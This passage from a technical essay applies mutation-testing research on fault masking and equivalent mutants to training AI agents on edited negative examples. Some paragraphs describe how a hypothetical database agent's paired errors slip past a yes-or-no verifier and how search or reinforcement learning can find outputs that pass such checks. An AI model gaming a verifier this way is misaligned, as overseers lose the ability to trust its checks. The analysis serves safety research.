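$$\frac{1}{n^r}\sum_{p=1}^{q}(2^{p-1}-1)(q-p+1)^r$$

Here $p$ is the position of the last faulty function. The first factor in the sum counts the ways to put at least one more fault before it, and the second comes from the functions that follow it. The exponential growth in Wah's result, which Gopinath and colleagues describe as an exponential weakening of the coupling effect, is in the number of survivors rather than the survival rate. A chain of 10 functions has 1,013 versions with several faults, and with one test the formula gives 1,981/$n$ survivors, or 1.96/$n$ per version. A chain of 20 has about a thousand times as many survivors but also about a thousand times as many versions, so the rate is 2.00/$n$. In a typical version with many faults, the last one is near the end of the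 chain, so few functions follow that could hide it. The risk grows with length mainly for programs with few faults.

Wah's analysis also favours overlapping tests. For ten faults, ten tests that each detect nine of them are less likely to miss a combination than ten tests that each detect only one, because many tests would have to miss the combination at once. Wah found that some kinds of test set detect every combination of faults.

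### Why the chance of masking is one in n

Gopinath and colleagues ask a narrower question. If a test detects a fault when it is the only one in the program, how likely is a second fault to mask it on the same test? They propose that such masking is rare and call this the composite fault hypothesis. It applies even to test suites that miss some simple faults, whereas the usual statement of the coupling effect covers only suites that catch them all. It also covers both simple and complex faults.

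They split the program into a function $g$ and a function $h$ that takes its output. On the test, the correct $g$ passes the value $j_0$ to $h$, which returns the right answer $k_0$. The first fault is in $g$ and makes it pass $j_a$ instead. Since the test detects this fault, the correct $h$ must turn $j_a$ into a wrong answer.

Now a second fault changes $h$ into $h_b$. The program with both faults passes the test only if $h_b$ turns the wrong value $j_a$ into the right answer $k_0$. If $h$ can receive $m$ different values and return $n$ different ones, there are $n^m$ possible functions to take its place, because each of the $m$ inputs can have any of the $n$ outputs. A function that masks the first fault must return $k_0$ for $j_a$ and can do anything with the remaining $m-1$ inputs, so there are $n^{m-1}$ of them. If all functions are equally likely, then

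$$P(\text{masking}) = \frac{n^{m-1}}{n^m} = \frac{1}{n}$$

For example, if $h$ can receive four values and return three, there are 81 possible functions, and 27 of them mask the fault.

In the mirror case, the test detects the fault in $h$, but a fault in $g$ may mask it. Gopinath and colleagues give the probability of masking as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of values that can pass from $g$ to $h$. This is generally too low, because it assumes that only one of those values makes the faulty $h$ return the right answer. On average about $m/n$ of them do, so the chance that the faulty $g$ passes one is again about $1/n$. The difference is large when many values can pass between the functions but few can come out at the end.

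The derivation assumes that the sets of inputs and outputs are finite, that the functions always return something, and that a faulty function has the same types of input and output as the correct one. It also assumes that all replacements are equally likely. Most importantly, it assumes that the two faults are separable, so the theory doesn't cover strongly interacting faults.

They also make a claim about separable faults that would matter a great deal for safety if true. Leaving recursion aside, they argue that two such faults together can cause a failure only on inputs where at least one of them causes a failure alone. Their proof assumes that if the final answer is right with only the first fault present, then $g$ must have passed on the right value. This does not follow, as a version of the database job shows. A record is three years old, and the agent should delete only records more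 than seven years old. One fault makes the agent calculate the record's age as five years, and another makes it use a limit of four years. The agent correctly keeps the record when only one of these faults is present, but deletes it when both are.

| Calculated age | Limit used | What happens to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Agent keeps it, correctly |
| 5 | 7 | Agent keeps it, correctly |
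| 3 | 4 | Agent keeps it, correctly |
| 5 | 4 | Agent deletes it |

The faults are separable, since the first affects the second only through the number it passes on, but they harm this record only when both are present. Other records would reveal each fault separately. For instance, a six-year-old record whose age comes out as eight is lost even with the correct limit. The backup in the temporary folder has the same structure, although it looks like a strong interaction, because saving it there passes on only a location. It is a harder case because no run reveals either change by itself. The $1/n$ formula does not apply to such failures, because it starts from a fault that some test has already detected. The argument about edited negatives therefore requires the parts of the compound failure to be separable and each part to do visible harm somewhere on its own.

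### Whether masking grows with the program

Wah and Gopinath et al. disagree about long programs. In Gopinath et al.'s 2017 analysis, the probability of masking stays at $1/n$ however many functions the program has.

The main reason is that they merge each fault-free function with a faulty neighbour and count the result as a single faulty function. They consider this legitimate because the tests have already detected each fault within the whole program, so its effect is known to pass through the fault-free parts. Wah keeps the fault-free functions separate, and each one adds to the chance of masking.

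After merging, every function in the chain is faulty, and every one returns the right value with a probability of $1/n$ whether its input was right or wrong. The same reasoning covers loops. After one pass through two faulty functions, a share $1/n$ of the values are right. In the next pass, $1/n$ of those stay right, and $1/n$ of the wrong values become right:

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n}$$

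The share therefore never changes. Crashes help, because a program that crashes partway through a loop has revealed its fault.

Which side is right depends on what one treats as random. A test shows that one particular wrong value survives the fault-free functions. With a second fault, a different wrong value may reach them, and the test doesn't show whether that value would survive. Merging hides this problem because it relies on the assumption that the combined function is as random as a single faulty one.

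A related difficulty is that $n$ counts the values a function could return, and real functions may return far fewer. A step might be able to return any 32-bit number but in practice return only 0 or 1. Earlier work cited by Gopinath and colleagues found that functions which map many inputs to few outputs tend to mask faults, and another group found that in one of ten tests an internal error failed to reach the output. Long chains offer more opportunities to lose information in this way, so the amount of information that reaches the end surely matters, even if program size may not matter in itself.

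### A number and a verdict

The formula implies that a second fault masks the first on a given test about once in 4.3 billion cases if the function returns a 32-bit number, which has $2^{32}$ possible values. If the function returns only yes or no, the probability is one half.

$n$ counts the possible values of the result being tested, not the test's two outcomes, pass and fail. It is about 4.3 billion when a test compares a 32-bit result with the expected one, and two when the result itself is a yes or a no.

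Gopinath and colleagues do not discuss AI models, but their formula suggests that combined errors are hardest to detect when the output is a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", because a useful output cannot have fewer than two possible values. Suppose a reviewer sees only the verdict at the end of an agent's work, and one error has made it wrong. A second error that changes the verdict will always restore the expected one. With a 32-bit result, a second error that changes the number will nearly always produce another wrong number.

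Real faults are not random functions, so the figure of one half should not be taken literally. Gopinath and colleagues note that a slightly faulty sorting program is much more likely than a program of the same type that shuffles its input. A function with a small fault usually behaves like the correct one, and the correct $h$ is known to let the first error through, so a slightly faulty $h$ probably does too.

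A small change to the model takes this into account. Suppose that the second fault alters $h$'s output on only a share $\varepsilon$ of its inputs, and that all altered outputs are equally likely. The fault masks the first error only if it alters the output for $j_a$ and also happens to choose the right one of the other $n-1$ values, so the probability is

$$P(\text{masking}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{n-1}$$

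A completely random function has $\varepsilon = (n-1)/n$, which gives a masking probability of $1/n$, as before. If the fault alters 2% of outputs, the masking probability is 2% for a two-valued verdict and less than one in 200 billion for a 32-bit number. Masking is still most likely for the verdict, but 2% is far below the 50% that a completely random function gives.

Real errors can also be worse than random ones. In the database example, the check compares two record counts and returns "match" or "mismatch". If the backup starts from the wrong year and the check independently picks one of 15 wrong years, each with a different count, the counts match one time in 15. If both wrong dates come from the same misreading, the counts always match. The formula gives one half, which is wrong in both cases.

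More tests help if they are different enough. With random functions, ten tests that each pass a different wrong value to $h$ would all miss the combination in only one of 1,024 cases, even with a yes-or-no output. But if an agent checks ten databases with the same misreading, they provide hardly more protection than one.

A verifier could also return more than a verdict of safe or unsafe. If it names one of nine risks and one of 20 steps whenever it finds a trajectory unsafe, it has 181 possible outputs. The extra detail helps only if somebody looks at it, because a system that just blocks everything marked unsafe and lets everything else through treats the 181 outputs as two.

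### When yes-or-no outputs do not mask

Proofs about logical expressions show that masking need not be common even when there are few possible outputs. If these expressions behaved like random functions with $n=2$, masking would occur half the time. Okun, Black and Yesha (2004), in *Fault Classes and Fault Coupling in Boolean Specifications*, studied expressions whose inputs and output are all true or false. They proved that for some important classes of fault, tests that detect the faults in isolation also detect them in combination, if the expression uses only a restricted set of operators. Kapoor (2006), in *Formal analysis of coupling hypothesis for logical faults*, proved that the coupling hypothesis always holds for a large number of classes of logical fault.

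A simple rule shows how the structure of an expression can prevent masking. Suppose the agent may delete a record only if it is old, the backup contains it and no court has ordered the company to keep it. A fault that drops one of these conditions can only turn a "keep" into a "delete". If a record is missing from the backup but meets the other two conditions, an agent that ignores the backup condition wrongly deletes it. An agent that also fails to check for a court order still deletes it, because dropping a second condition cannot turn the "delete" back into a "keep" and hide the first fault.

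A rule that compares two answers behaves differently. If it checks whether two statements have the same truth value, and separate faults reverse each of them, its result is still correct on every input, although either fault alone would make every result wrong. This is why the two matching dates in the backup example escape detection. A check against an independently obtained count, say 10,000 records, would have caught the missing 500.

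### Real changes to 25 Java libraries

To measure masking in practice, Gopinath and colleagues used 25 libraries from Apache Commons, a collection of open-source Java software. For each past change to a library, they made a patch that reversed it, applied the patch to the library's latest version and ran the latest tests. They kept only patches that compiled and made at least one test fail. This gave them faults from real development, such as bugs that programmers had since fixed.

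They then combined patches into random pairs, with at most 100 pairs per library, and ran the tests again. Removing the pairs that did not compile left 1,126. About 99.9% of the tests that had detected a fault on its own also detected the pair (95% confidence interval 99.8% to 100%). Each pair also caused an average of 0.04 test failures that neither patch had caused alone.

For one large library, Commons Math, they combined up to 64 patches at a time, in 342 combinations. The overall estimate was about 99%. The averages for each size show a little more:

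| Patches combined | Tests failing with patches applied separately | Of these, tests passing with all patches applied | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.67 | 0.03 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 14.67 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 30.53 | 0.17 | 0.6% |
| 16 | 59.25 | 0.42 | 0.7% |
| 32 | 109.85 | 1.37 | 1.2% |
| 64 | 220.25 | 3.00 | 1.4% |

The share of lost tests is small throughout, but it is more than three times as high for 64 patches as for two. A constant rate of masking would not produce this rise. But if each additional patch had its own 0.4% chance of hiding a given failure, 64 patches would hide about a fifth of the failures, far more than they did. The data do not settle the dispute with Wah, because they come from varying the number of faults in one library, not the length of the chain.

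Gopinath and colleagues call their study the first confirmation of the general coupling effect, as opposed to the version for mutants. It improves on the early experiments by using faults from real code. But reversing a change can also remove a feature or an improvement, and the latest tests often include some that programmers wrote for that change, so they easily detect its absence.

BeanUtils differs sharply from the other libraries. Its average number of failing tests fell from 4.8 for the separate patches to 1.6 for the pairs, so two thirds of the tests that had detected a fault no longer did. Only five of the library's patches made tests fail, so there were at most ten pairs, and a single unusual patch would appear in four of them. In another library, Commons IO, pairs lost about 7% of the failing tests. These two libraries barely affect the overall figure, because it is the slope of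 a line fitted through all pairs, and pairs that fail dozens of tests influence the slope much more than pairs that fail five.

In 15 of the 23 libraries with at least one pair, no test was lost, probably because two random changes to a large library usually affect different features and few tests run both. The 99.9% therefore depends on how rarely the faults interacted as well as on what happened when they did. An agent's errors have more opportunity to interact, because each step of a trajectory builds on the results of earlier steps.

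## Combined faults that escape tests for their parts

Masking seems to be rare when a test has already caught each fault on its own, but the theory behind that result covers only separable faults. Gopinath and colleagues use a very short program to show that some faults are not separable. The program takes two values, x and y, and swaps them. A programmer could write the wrong name in either of two places:

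| Code | Result for x = 2, y = 5 |
|---|---|
| `return y, x` (correct) | 5, 2 |
| `return x, x` (first name wrong) | 2, 2 |
| `return y, y` (second name wrong) | 5, 5 |
| `return x, y` (both names wrong) | 2, 5 |

Separating the two faults would require splitting the program into a function $g$ and a function $h$ that takes $g$'s output, with one fault in each. Suppose that both functions can only rearrange or repeat the two values. With only the fault in $g$, the program returns one value twice. The correct $h$ cannot have lost the other value, because the correct program returns both, so the faulty $g$ must have lost it. With both faults, the faulty $h$ would never receive that value and so could not return it. But the program with both faults does return both values, so no such split exists.

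Gopinath and colleagues conclude that no compiler could remove the interaction by reordering the work. Their conclusion depends on what $g$ may pass to $h$. If $g$ could also pass a record of which version of $g$ had run, $h$ could use it, and any two faults would count as separable. Whether two faults interact strongly therefore depends partly on how one describes the program.

Tests can still catch the combination when faults interact strongly. For example, any test with two different numbers detects all three faulty versions of the swap program. But the theory no longer gives a reason to expect that tests will catch the combination.

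The same pattern is more worrying in an agent's commands. Suppose the database agent should run "copy database archive", with the source first and the destination second. If it gets one name wrong, it runs "copy database database" or "copy archive archive". Either command copies something onto itself and creates no new backup, which a decent check would detect. If it gets both names wrong, it runs "copy archive database" and overwrites the live database with the old backup in the archive.

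Training on the two single errors could even make the disastrous combination, "copy archive database", more likely. DPO lowers the probability of the tokens that follow an inserted error, so a pair with "copy archive archive" as its bad output makes the second "archive" less likely after "copy archive". Some other word has to become more likely there, and the obvious candidate is "database". But the pair also makes the agent less likely to begin with "copy archive", so the disaster could become more or less likely overall.

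### Where a combination can fail

Gopinath and colleagues argue that two separable faults can cause a failure only on inputs where at least one of them causes a failure alone. A counterexample is the three-year-old record that an agent deletes only when both its age calculation and its limit are wrong. However, the argument works in the simplest case they discuss, where $g$ and $h$ should both return their input unchanged. Let $i$ be the set of inputs that fail when only $g$ is faulty, and $j$ the set that fail when only $h$ is faulty. If an input is in neither set, the faulty $g$ returns it unchanged, and then so does the faulty $h$. The combination can therefore fail only on inputs in $i \cup j$, the inputs that belong to at least one of the sets.

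This works because a correct $h$ that returns its input unchanged, or that always gives different outputs for different inputs, gives a wrong output for every wrong value it receives. The correct seven-year limit does not, since it treats ages of three and five alike, so the error in the age has no effect until the limit is wrong too. Agents make many decisions like this, reducing a lot of information to a choice between two actions.

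When the faults interact strongly, there is no $g$ and $h$ to follow a value through, so the combination could fail on any input. Gopinath and colleagues accept that their limit also does not hold for recursion, where a function receives its own earlier output. For example, an agent uses the same function to copy records to a temporary server and then from there to the archive. A fault in the function swaps the day and the month in every date, so the second copy undoes the error of the first. Another fault makes the agent skip the temporary server, which is harmless on its own. With both faults, the agent copies the records only once, and 3 April arrives in the archive as 4 March.

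### Saving the hypothesis by definition

Gopinath and colleagues suggest treating an inseparable combination of faults as a new simple fault. This is reasonable for the swap program, but it risks circularity. Suppose a test suite catches every simple fault on a tester's list but misses a combination of two of them. The miss counts against the coupling effect only if the two faults are separable. Otherwise, the combination becomes another simple fault that the list left out, so strongly interacting faults cannot refute the hypothesis.

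Nobody can say when such a list is complete, because any strong interaction can add a new entry. Gopinath and colleagues raise this problem themselves. The argument about edited negatives has the same problem. Its premise that compound failures break down into single ones could be defended by calling every exception a single error, but then the edited negatives would have to include those exceptions too. In the example, someone would have to think of "copy archive database" as an error in its own right.

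Gopinath and colleagues combined reversed patches in the Commons Math library and counted the tests that failed with the combined patches but with none of the separate ones. On average, there were 0.25 such tests for 16 patches and 2.25 for 64. These new failures rose ninefold, while the number of pairs among the patches rose about seventeenfold. The researchers think strong interaction may be rare, about as common as masking. Their count is a rough guide to how often combined faults interact, because separable faults can also cause new failures, and a test that was already failing cannot reveal a new one.

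### Combinations that are harder to catch than their parts

Most higher-order mutants are easy to kill, so Jia and Harman (2009) looked for the exceptions in *Higher Order Mutation Testing*. Harman, Jia and Langdon argued for this work in a 2010 manifesto. Their classification compares the tests that kill a combination with the tests that kill its parts.

Suppose tests 1, 2 and 3 kill mutant A, and tests 2, 3 and 4 kill mutant B. The combination could then turn out in several ways:

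| Tests that kill A and B combined | Type of combination | A single test that kills A and B but misses the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Ordinary | None |
| 1, 4 | Subsuming | Test 2 |
| 2 | Strongly subsuming | Test 3 |
| 5 | Decoupled | Test 2 |

A combination of faults is subsuming if the number of tests that detect it is smaller than the number that detect one or more of its faults on their own. It is strongly subsuming if at least one test detects it and every test that does also detects each fault on its own. It is decoupled if no test that detects it also detects any of its faults on their own.

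*Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (Wong, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two changes to a program and three tests. One change reverses a condition, which sends the program down the wrong branch, and the other reverses the answer it returns. Each change alone makes two tests fail, but the combination makes only one fail, because the second reversal often undoes the first.

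A strongly subsuming combination can be as easy to catch as its parts. If exactly the same two tests kill A, B and their combination, the combination is strongly subsuming, but any suite that catches either part also catches the combination. *Do Mutations of Strongly Subsuming Second-Order Mutants Really Mask Each Other?*, by Diniz, Ferreira and colleagues, cites earlier work in which more than 84% of strongly subsuming pairs had exactly the same killing tests as their parts.

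Diniz and colleagues searched nine Java programs for strongly subsuming pairs and found 44,920. The programs had 16,471 first-order mutants in total, which form about 28 million pairs within the same program, so roughly one pair in 600 was strongly subsuming. If the 84% holds for these programs too, at most about one pair in 4,000 was strongly subsuming and could also escape a test suite that catches both parts. This estimate excludes combinations that escape in other ways, such as the decoupled one in the table.

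Combinations of real changes gave similar figures. Among Gopinath and colleagues' 1,126 pairs of reversed Apache patches, 56 were subsuming and two were strongly subsuming, or about one in 560. Two cases are too few for the similarity to be strong evidence. More reassuringly, none of the pairs was decoupled, so for every pair, at least one test in the full suite that caught a part also caught the combination.

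These combinations make up a small share of all pairs, but they are still numerous. The nine Java programs had almost three strongly subsuming pairs for every first-order mutant.

### Do the two faults have to meet?

The usual explanation for strongly subsuming mutants is that the faults partly mask each other. Diniz and colleagues checked whether the tests that killed each pair ran both changed pieces of code. In 53.5% of the pairs, every killing test ran both. In 43.5%, each killing test ran only one, and the remaining 3% were mixed.

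One of their examples is a program that classifies triangles by side length. The first fault sets a counter to −1 instead of 1. The program therefore never evaluates the part of a later condition that contains the second fault, and it returns a wrong answer because of the first fault alone.

Diniz and colleagues conclude that the faults in nearly half the pairs do not mask each other. This conclusion is too strong, because they looked only at tests that fail when both faults are present. When one fault hides another, the test passes, so it is not in their sample. A fault can also hide another by preventing the program from reaching it, as when a crash during the backup stops the database agent before it makes a faulty deletion.

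The useful finding for training is that a combination of two errors can behave unlike an ordinary combination even when the errors are not both active. A reviewer who looks only for places where one error directly changes the result of another will miss some cases.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

A separate line of research is sometimes taken as evidence that failures are simple. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two.

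One study compared 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with the findings of earlier studies. In an earlier study of medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws. Only three of the 109 usable cases needed more than two conditions to trigger the flaw, and the most complex needed four. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Testing all pairs of inputs was less effective for a planning system on a NASA spacecraft, where it found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of those in the engine and interfaces.

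The pattern has held up since. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, reports in *Our Research Program* that thousands of failure reports show all or nearly all failures involve at most six interacting variables. In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn (2016) reproduce the distribution with a model based on how branch conditions are distributed in code and what proportion of combinations testers see.

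However, the number of conditions needed to trigger a failure can differ from the number of faults that cause it. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a failure that occurs when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. A single wrong line can cause this failure if the program reaches that line only when both conditions hold. The database agent's two matching wrong dates are two faults, but they need no special input and cause damage whenever the agent runs the job. Even if none of a program's failures needs more than two conditions, the program could still contain any number of faults that hide one another.

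The studies also count only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Of the 342 medical recalls, 233 lacked the information needed to count the conditions. If a failure needs seven particular settings, each with a one in ten chance, it occurs once in ten million runs and may never produce a report.

The results can still help developers decide where to look for bad behaviour. An agent that handles each setting correctly on its own may fail when two are combined. The studies suggest that testing all combinations of up to six settings would expose most such failures in ordinary software. But Kuhn and colleagues warn that this approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and most of what agents do depends on such sequences.

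### What it costs to cover combinations

Testers can cover every combination of a few settings with far fewer tests than it would take to test everything. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. Testing everything would take $10^{20}$ tests. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the inputs and 10,000 ways to set each group of four, so there are 48,450,000 four-way combinations. But each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations. In the ideal case 10,000 tests are enough, and in practice perhaps 20,000. One tool covered all pairs of values in 180 tests.

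A tester can pack thousands of combinations into one test without spoiling it, because every test must give each input some value and the values need not be wrong. Developers cannot do the same with bad outputs made by editing good ones. An output with 20 errors also contains 190 pairs of errors, but it is no longer a small edit of a good output. With DPO, learning to avoid one of the errors also slows learning about the rest. To teach a model about one particular combination, the developer needs a preference pair that isolates it.

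With 100 types of edit, the number of combinations of different types grows quickly:

| Edits in each combination | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 |

Xu, He and colleagues' SaFeR-ToolKit has 18,654 training pairs. With 100 types of edit, a dataset of that size could include every combination of two types more than three times, but only about a ninth of the combinations of three. The position of each edit also matters. A 20-step trajectory, with at most one edit per step and every type possible at every step, allows 2,000 single edits, 1.9 million combinations of two and 1.14 billion of three.

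Most of these combinations would teach the model nothing beyond what the single edits teach. If one pair in 600 were strongly subsuming, as in the Java programs, the 4,950 pairs of edit types would include about eight. There is no particular reason to expect the same rate in an agent's behaviour, but at any low rate, a developer who samples combinations at random would spend nearly all the effort on ordinary ones.

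### Rare at random, common after selection

All these rates describe combinations chosen at random or by exhaustive listing, so they measure how likely a bad combination is when nothing favours it. Two kinds of process make bad combinations more likely.

Optimization can find combinations that escape a set of tests even when they are rare. If one combination in 4,000 escapes, a single random try will almost certainly fail to find one, but 10,000 tries have a 92% chance of finding at least one. A guided search can do much better. *Finding Higher Order Mutants Using Variational Execution* (Chen, 2018) started with 33 first-order mutants, which can form up to 8.6 billion combinations. Of these, 38 were strongly subsuming. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, found 36 of them in 50 seconds. A complete search found all 38 in 4.5 seconds. An attacker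 who looks for instructions that get past a verifier runs a search of this general kind. So does reinforcement learning when the reward depends on passing the verifier, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

The other process removes only visible errors. In 100 runs of the database job, the agent might get the backup's start date wrong 10% of the time and, independently, the check's start date wrong 10% of the time.

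| Start dates | Runs before filtering | Runs that pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 81 |
| One wrong | 18 | 0 |
| Both wrong, and matching | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the 19 faulty runs has both errors, and it is the only faulty run left after filtering. If developers train the agent to imitate the 82 runs that passed, they teach it that a wrong date in the backup always goes with the same wrong date in the check. An agent that learned this perfectly would never fail the check again, but it would destroy records in 1.2% of runs instead of 1%. Repeating the procedure would change nothing, because every run would already pass.

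The coupling effect gives no protection here, because it concerns the share of all combined faults that escape the tests, and the filter has already removed the ones that don't. Edited negatives have an advantage over this kind of filtering because a developer can make one pair for the wrong date in the backup and another for the wrong date in the check, whether or not the check would detect either error. The advantage shrinks if the same model also trains on filtered runs, since those reinforce the two errors together.

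### Using the search for training

Developers can run the same kind of search to find combinations worth training on. Wong and colleagues' complete search treats every possible change as an on/off switch. Their method runs the program once and tracks all the differences the switches make, instead of running it once for each setting of the switches. For each test, this gives a logical formula that describes which combinations fail. A solver then uses the formulas to list all the strongly subsuming mutants.

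The complete search works only for small and medium-sized programs. Most of the strongly subsuming mutants it found combined fewer than four changes, usually within the same method or class. Wong and colleagues then built a faster search that tries such combinations first. In larger programs with tens of thousands of first-order mutants, the faster search found many strongly subsuming mutants, while existing searches found hardly any.

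This suggests that developers can train on combinations without trying them all. For an agent, they could begin with edits to neighbouring steps, or to steps that use the same file. If the edits included "save the backup in the temporary folder" and "empty the temporary folder at the end", a simulation could run all 4,950 pairs and flag the ones that leave no copy of the old records, even if nobody had thought of the temporary folder in advance. Each result could then supply a training pair whose outputs share the first edit and differ only in the second.

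The method has two important limits. It can combine only edits already on its list, and Wong and colleagues' list came from just three kinds of change to operators. It also needs a test that detects the harm. By definition, at least one test kills a strongly subsuming mutant, so the results never include a combination that passes every test, however harmful it is. In the database job, the search would find the two matching wrong dates only if the simulation also counted the records that survived.

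## Edits that turn out not to be errors

Developers who train on either single edits or combinations of edits assume that an output they mark as bad is worse than the original. Mutation testers have long known that a similar assumption fails for programs, because some of the changes they insert don't affect what the program does.

### Why a change can make no difference

The following loop, adapted from an example by Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, counts up to the length of a text:

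```
start = 0
while start != length:
    start = start + 1
```

Changing `!=` to `<` has no effect because other lines set `start` to zero and raise it by one at a time, so it reaches the length without passing it. The two versions would differ only if `start` could begin above the length, in which case the original would run forever and the edited version would stop at once.

A test can detect a change only if the program reaches the changed code, the code does something different, and the difference reaches the output. Kushigian and colleagues sorted 215 equivalent mutants by the first of these steps that failed. In 2%, the program never reached the changed code. In 67%, including cases like the loop, the changed code did the same thing as the original. In the remaining 31%, the code did something different but the difference never reached the output, for instance because a later line overwrote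 the wrong value before anything used it.

No procedure can recognize every equivalent mutant. To see why, take any program P and put it inside a function:

```
def f():
    run(P)
    return 0
```

Suppose a program runs another program, P, and then returns 0, while a mutant of it runs P and then returns 1. If P finishes, the two versions give different results. If P runs forever, neither version returns anything, so they are equivalent. A procedure that could always tell whether a mutant is equivalent could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

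Most individual cases are much easier. Kushigian and colleagues judged 1,992 mutants by hand in about five minutes each, although one took more than an hour. Their tool found 29% of the equivalent mutants using ten simple rules. They also had to decide what counts as a difference, and chose to ignore running time. An agent's actions are probably harder to judge, because their effects can depend on what other people and programs do later.

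### Three percent or thirty-nine

Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, put the share of equivalent mutants in real software at 4% to 39%. They cite Madeyski, Orzeszyna and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming the Equivalent Mutant Problem*, who made mutants of four Java libraries and ran the libraries' own tests. For each library, they then judged by hand a random 50 of the mutants that survived. Scaling up from these samples reproduces the range:

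| Library | Mutants | Survivors | Equivalent, out of 50 survivors | Estimated share of all mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbecue | 1,112 | 661 | 33 | 39% |
| Commons IO | 5,983 | 972 | 13 | 4% |
| Commons Lang | 17,833 | 4,973 | 12 | 7% |
| Commons Math | 21,691 | 4,974 | 11 | 5% |

The 39% comes from the smallest library, and the shares for the other three are between 4% and 7%. Kushigian and colleagues found lower shares in seven Java projects, from 1.8% to 5.2%, with a median of 3.0%.

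How many edits turn out not to be errors depends heavily on the kinds of change a tool makes. One common kind adds one to a variable or subtracts one from it, sometimes after the program has last used the variable, so the change has no effect. Kushigian and colleagues calculate that this kind produced 95% of the equivalent mutants (edited programs that behave the same as the original) that a detection tool found in an earlier study. Their own mutants did not include this kind of change.

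Figures also differ because some are percentages of all mutants and others are percentages of the survivors. If five of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80, those five are among the 20 survivors, so equivalent mutants are 5% of the total but 25% of the survivors.

Subtle changes are more likely to be equivalent. Replacing `a < b` with `a >= b` reverses the condition for every input, so almost any test that runs the line will fail. Replacing it with `a != b` changes the result only when `a` is greater than `b`. Detecting that change takes a more demanding test, but if `a` is never greater than `b` in the program, the change is equivalent. Kushigian and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. It should apply to edited negatives too, since their makers want changes that are small and hard to spot.

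### Asking a model whether an edit matters

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that uses one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, both to insert faults into code and to judge whether they are real. ACH gives the model a piece of an app's code and a description of a past privacy bug, and prompts it to write a version with a similar bug. It then shows the same model both versions and prompts it to say whether they always do the same thing and, if not, to explain how they could differ. A third prompt is used to generate a test that passes on the original and fails on the altered version.

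The model produced 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests. A quarter of those were exact copies of the original. Foster and colleagues checked 381 others by hand and found 137 (36%) equivalent to the original. That share is far above the 3% in Kushigian and colleagues' study, partly because ACH had already discarded every mutant that the existing tests could catch.

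In 93 of the 137 edits, the model had added only a comment, which has no effect on the program. In one case, it wrote a comment describing a bug that skipped a check for inactive users but left the code unchanged. Comments like this can mislead the judge into treating the mutant as faulty. An agent's trajectory could mislead a judge in the same way if the agent writes that it will skip a check but then runs it.

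Counting "unsure" as "equivalent", the judge had a precision of 0.79 (79% of the mutants it flagged as equivalent really were) and a recall of 0.47 (it flagged just under half of the equivalent mutants). When a simple program first removed added comments and exact copies, the two steps together had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.96. Foster and colleagues do not credit the model with great skill at judging programs, because most of its mutants either obviously changed the behaviour or obviously changed nothing.

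Suppose developers make 1,000 edited negatives and 360 of them are harmless. A judge with the lower scores would remove 169 harmless edits and 45 harmful ones, leaving 786 edits, of which 24% would be harmless. With the higher scores, about 2% of the remaining edits would be harmless.

Foster and colleagues consider equivalent mutants relatively unimportant for ACH, because these mutants can never lead to a test that ACH would accept and so only waste computing time. Preference training has no later step that filters out harmless edits, so every one the judge misses becomes a training pair.

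Shu and colleagues compared how well 13 language models judge equivalence, using 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants. They trained on half of each set and tested on the other half. Their main score, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each of the two possible answers, then averages the two results. The last row below is calculated from the makeup of the test sets, for comparison.

| Judge | Java | C |
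|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on both languages | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Best model trained on one language | 86.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4 without training or examples | 53.6% | 19.4% |
| Always answering "not equivalent" | 45.9% | 14.3% |

GPT-4 did only slightly better than a judge that always answers "not equivalent". But Shu and colleagues used a 2023 version and tested no reasoning models, so GPT-4's scores are a poor guide to current models. The trained models' scores may overstate how well they would do on new software, because the two halves contained mutants of the same few programs.

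Shu and colleagues also examined 129 wrong judgments. In 32 of them, the model failed to account for a condition that earlier lines had established. Another 33 involved comparisons that hold for different ranges of values. In a collision-avoidance program, for example, a mutant replaced "at least the minimum separation" with "exactly the minimum separation", and the model judged the two versions equivalent.

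### What a harmless edit teaches

If the database agent saves its backup in one archive folder and the edited version uses another that is just as good, the training pair still marks the edited version as worse. Wrong labels like this in training data are called label noise.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyze how much random label noise harms DPO and related methods. They assume that each label is wrong with the same probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others. They also assume that the model's internal vectors for the prompts form two clusters, that the right answer is a single token that depends on the cluster, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the model's error rate on new pairs stays near zero until $\epsilon$ gets close to one half. With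 more training pairs, $\epsilon$ can get closer to one half before the error rate rises.

For less compact clusters, the number of pairs needed to withstand a noise rate of $\epsilon$ grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\epsilon)^2}$$

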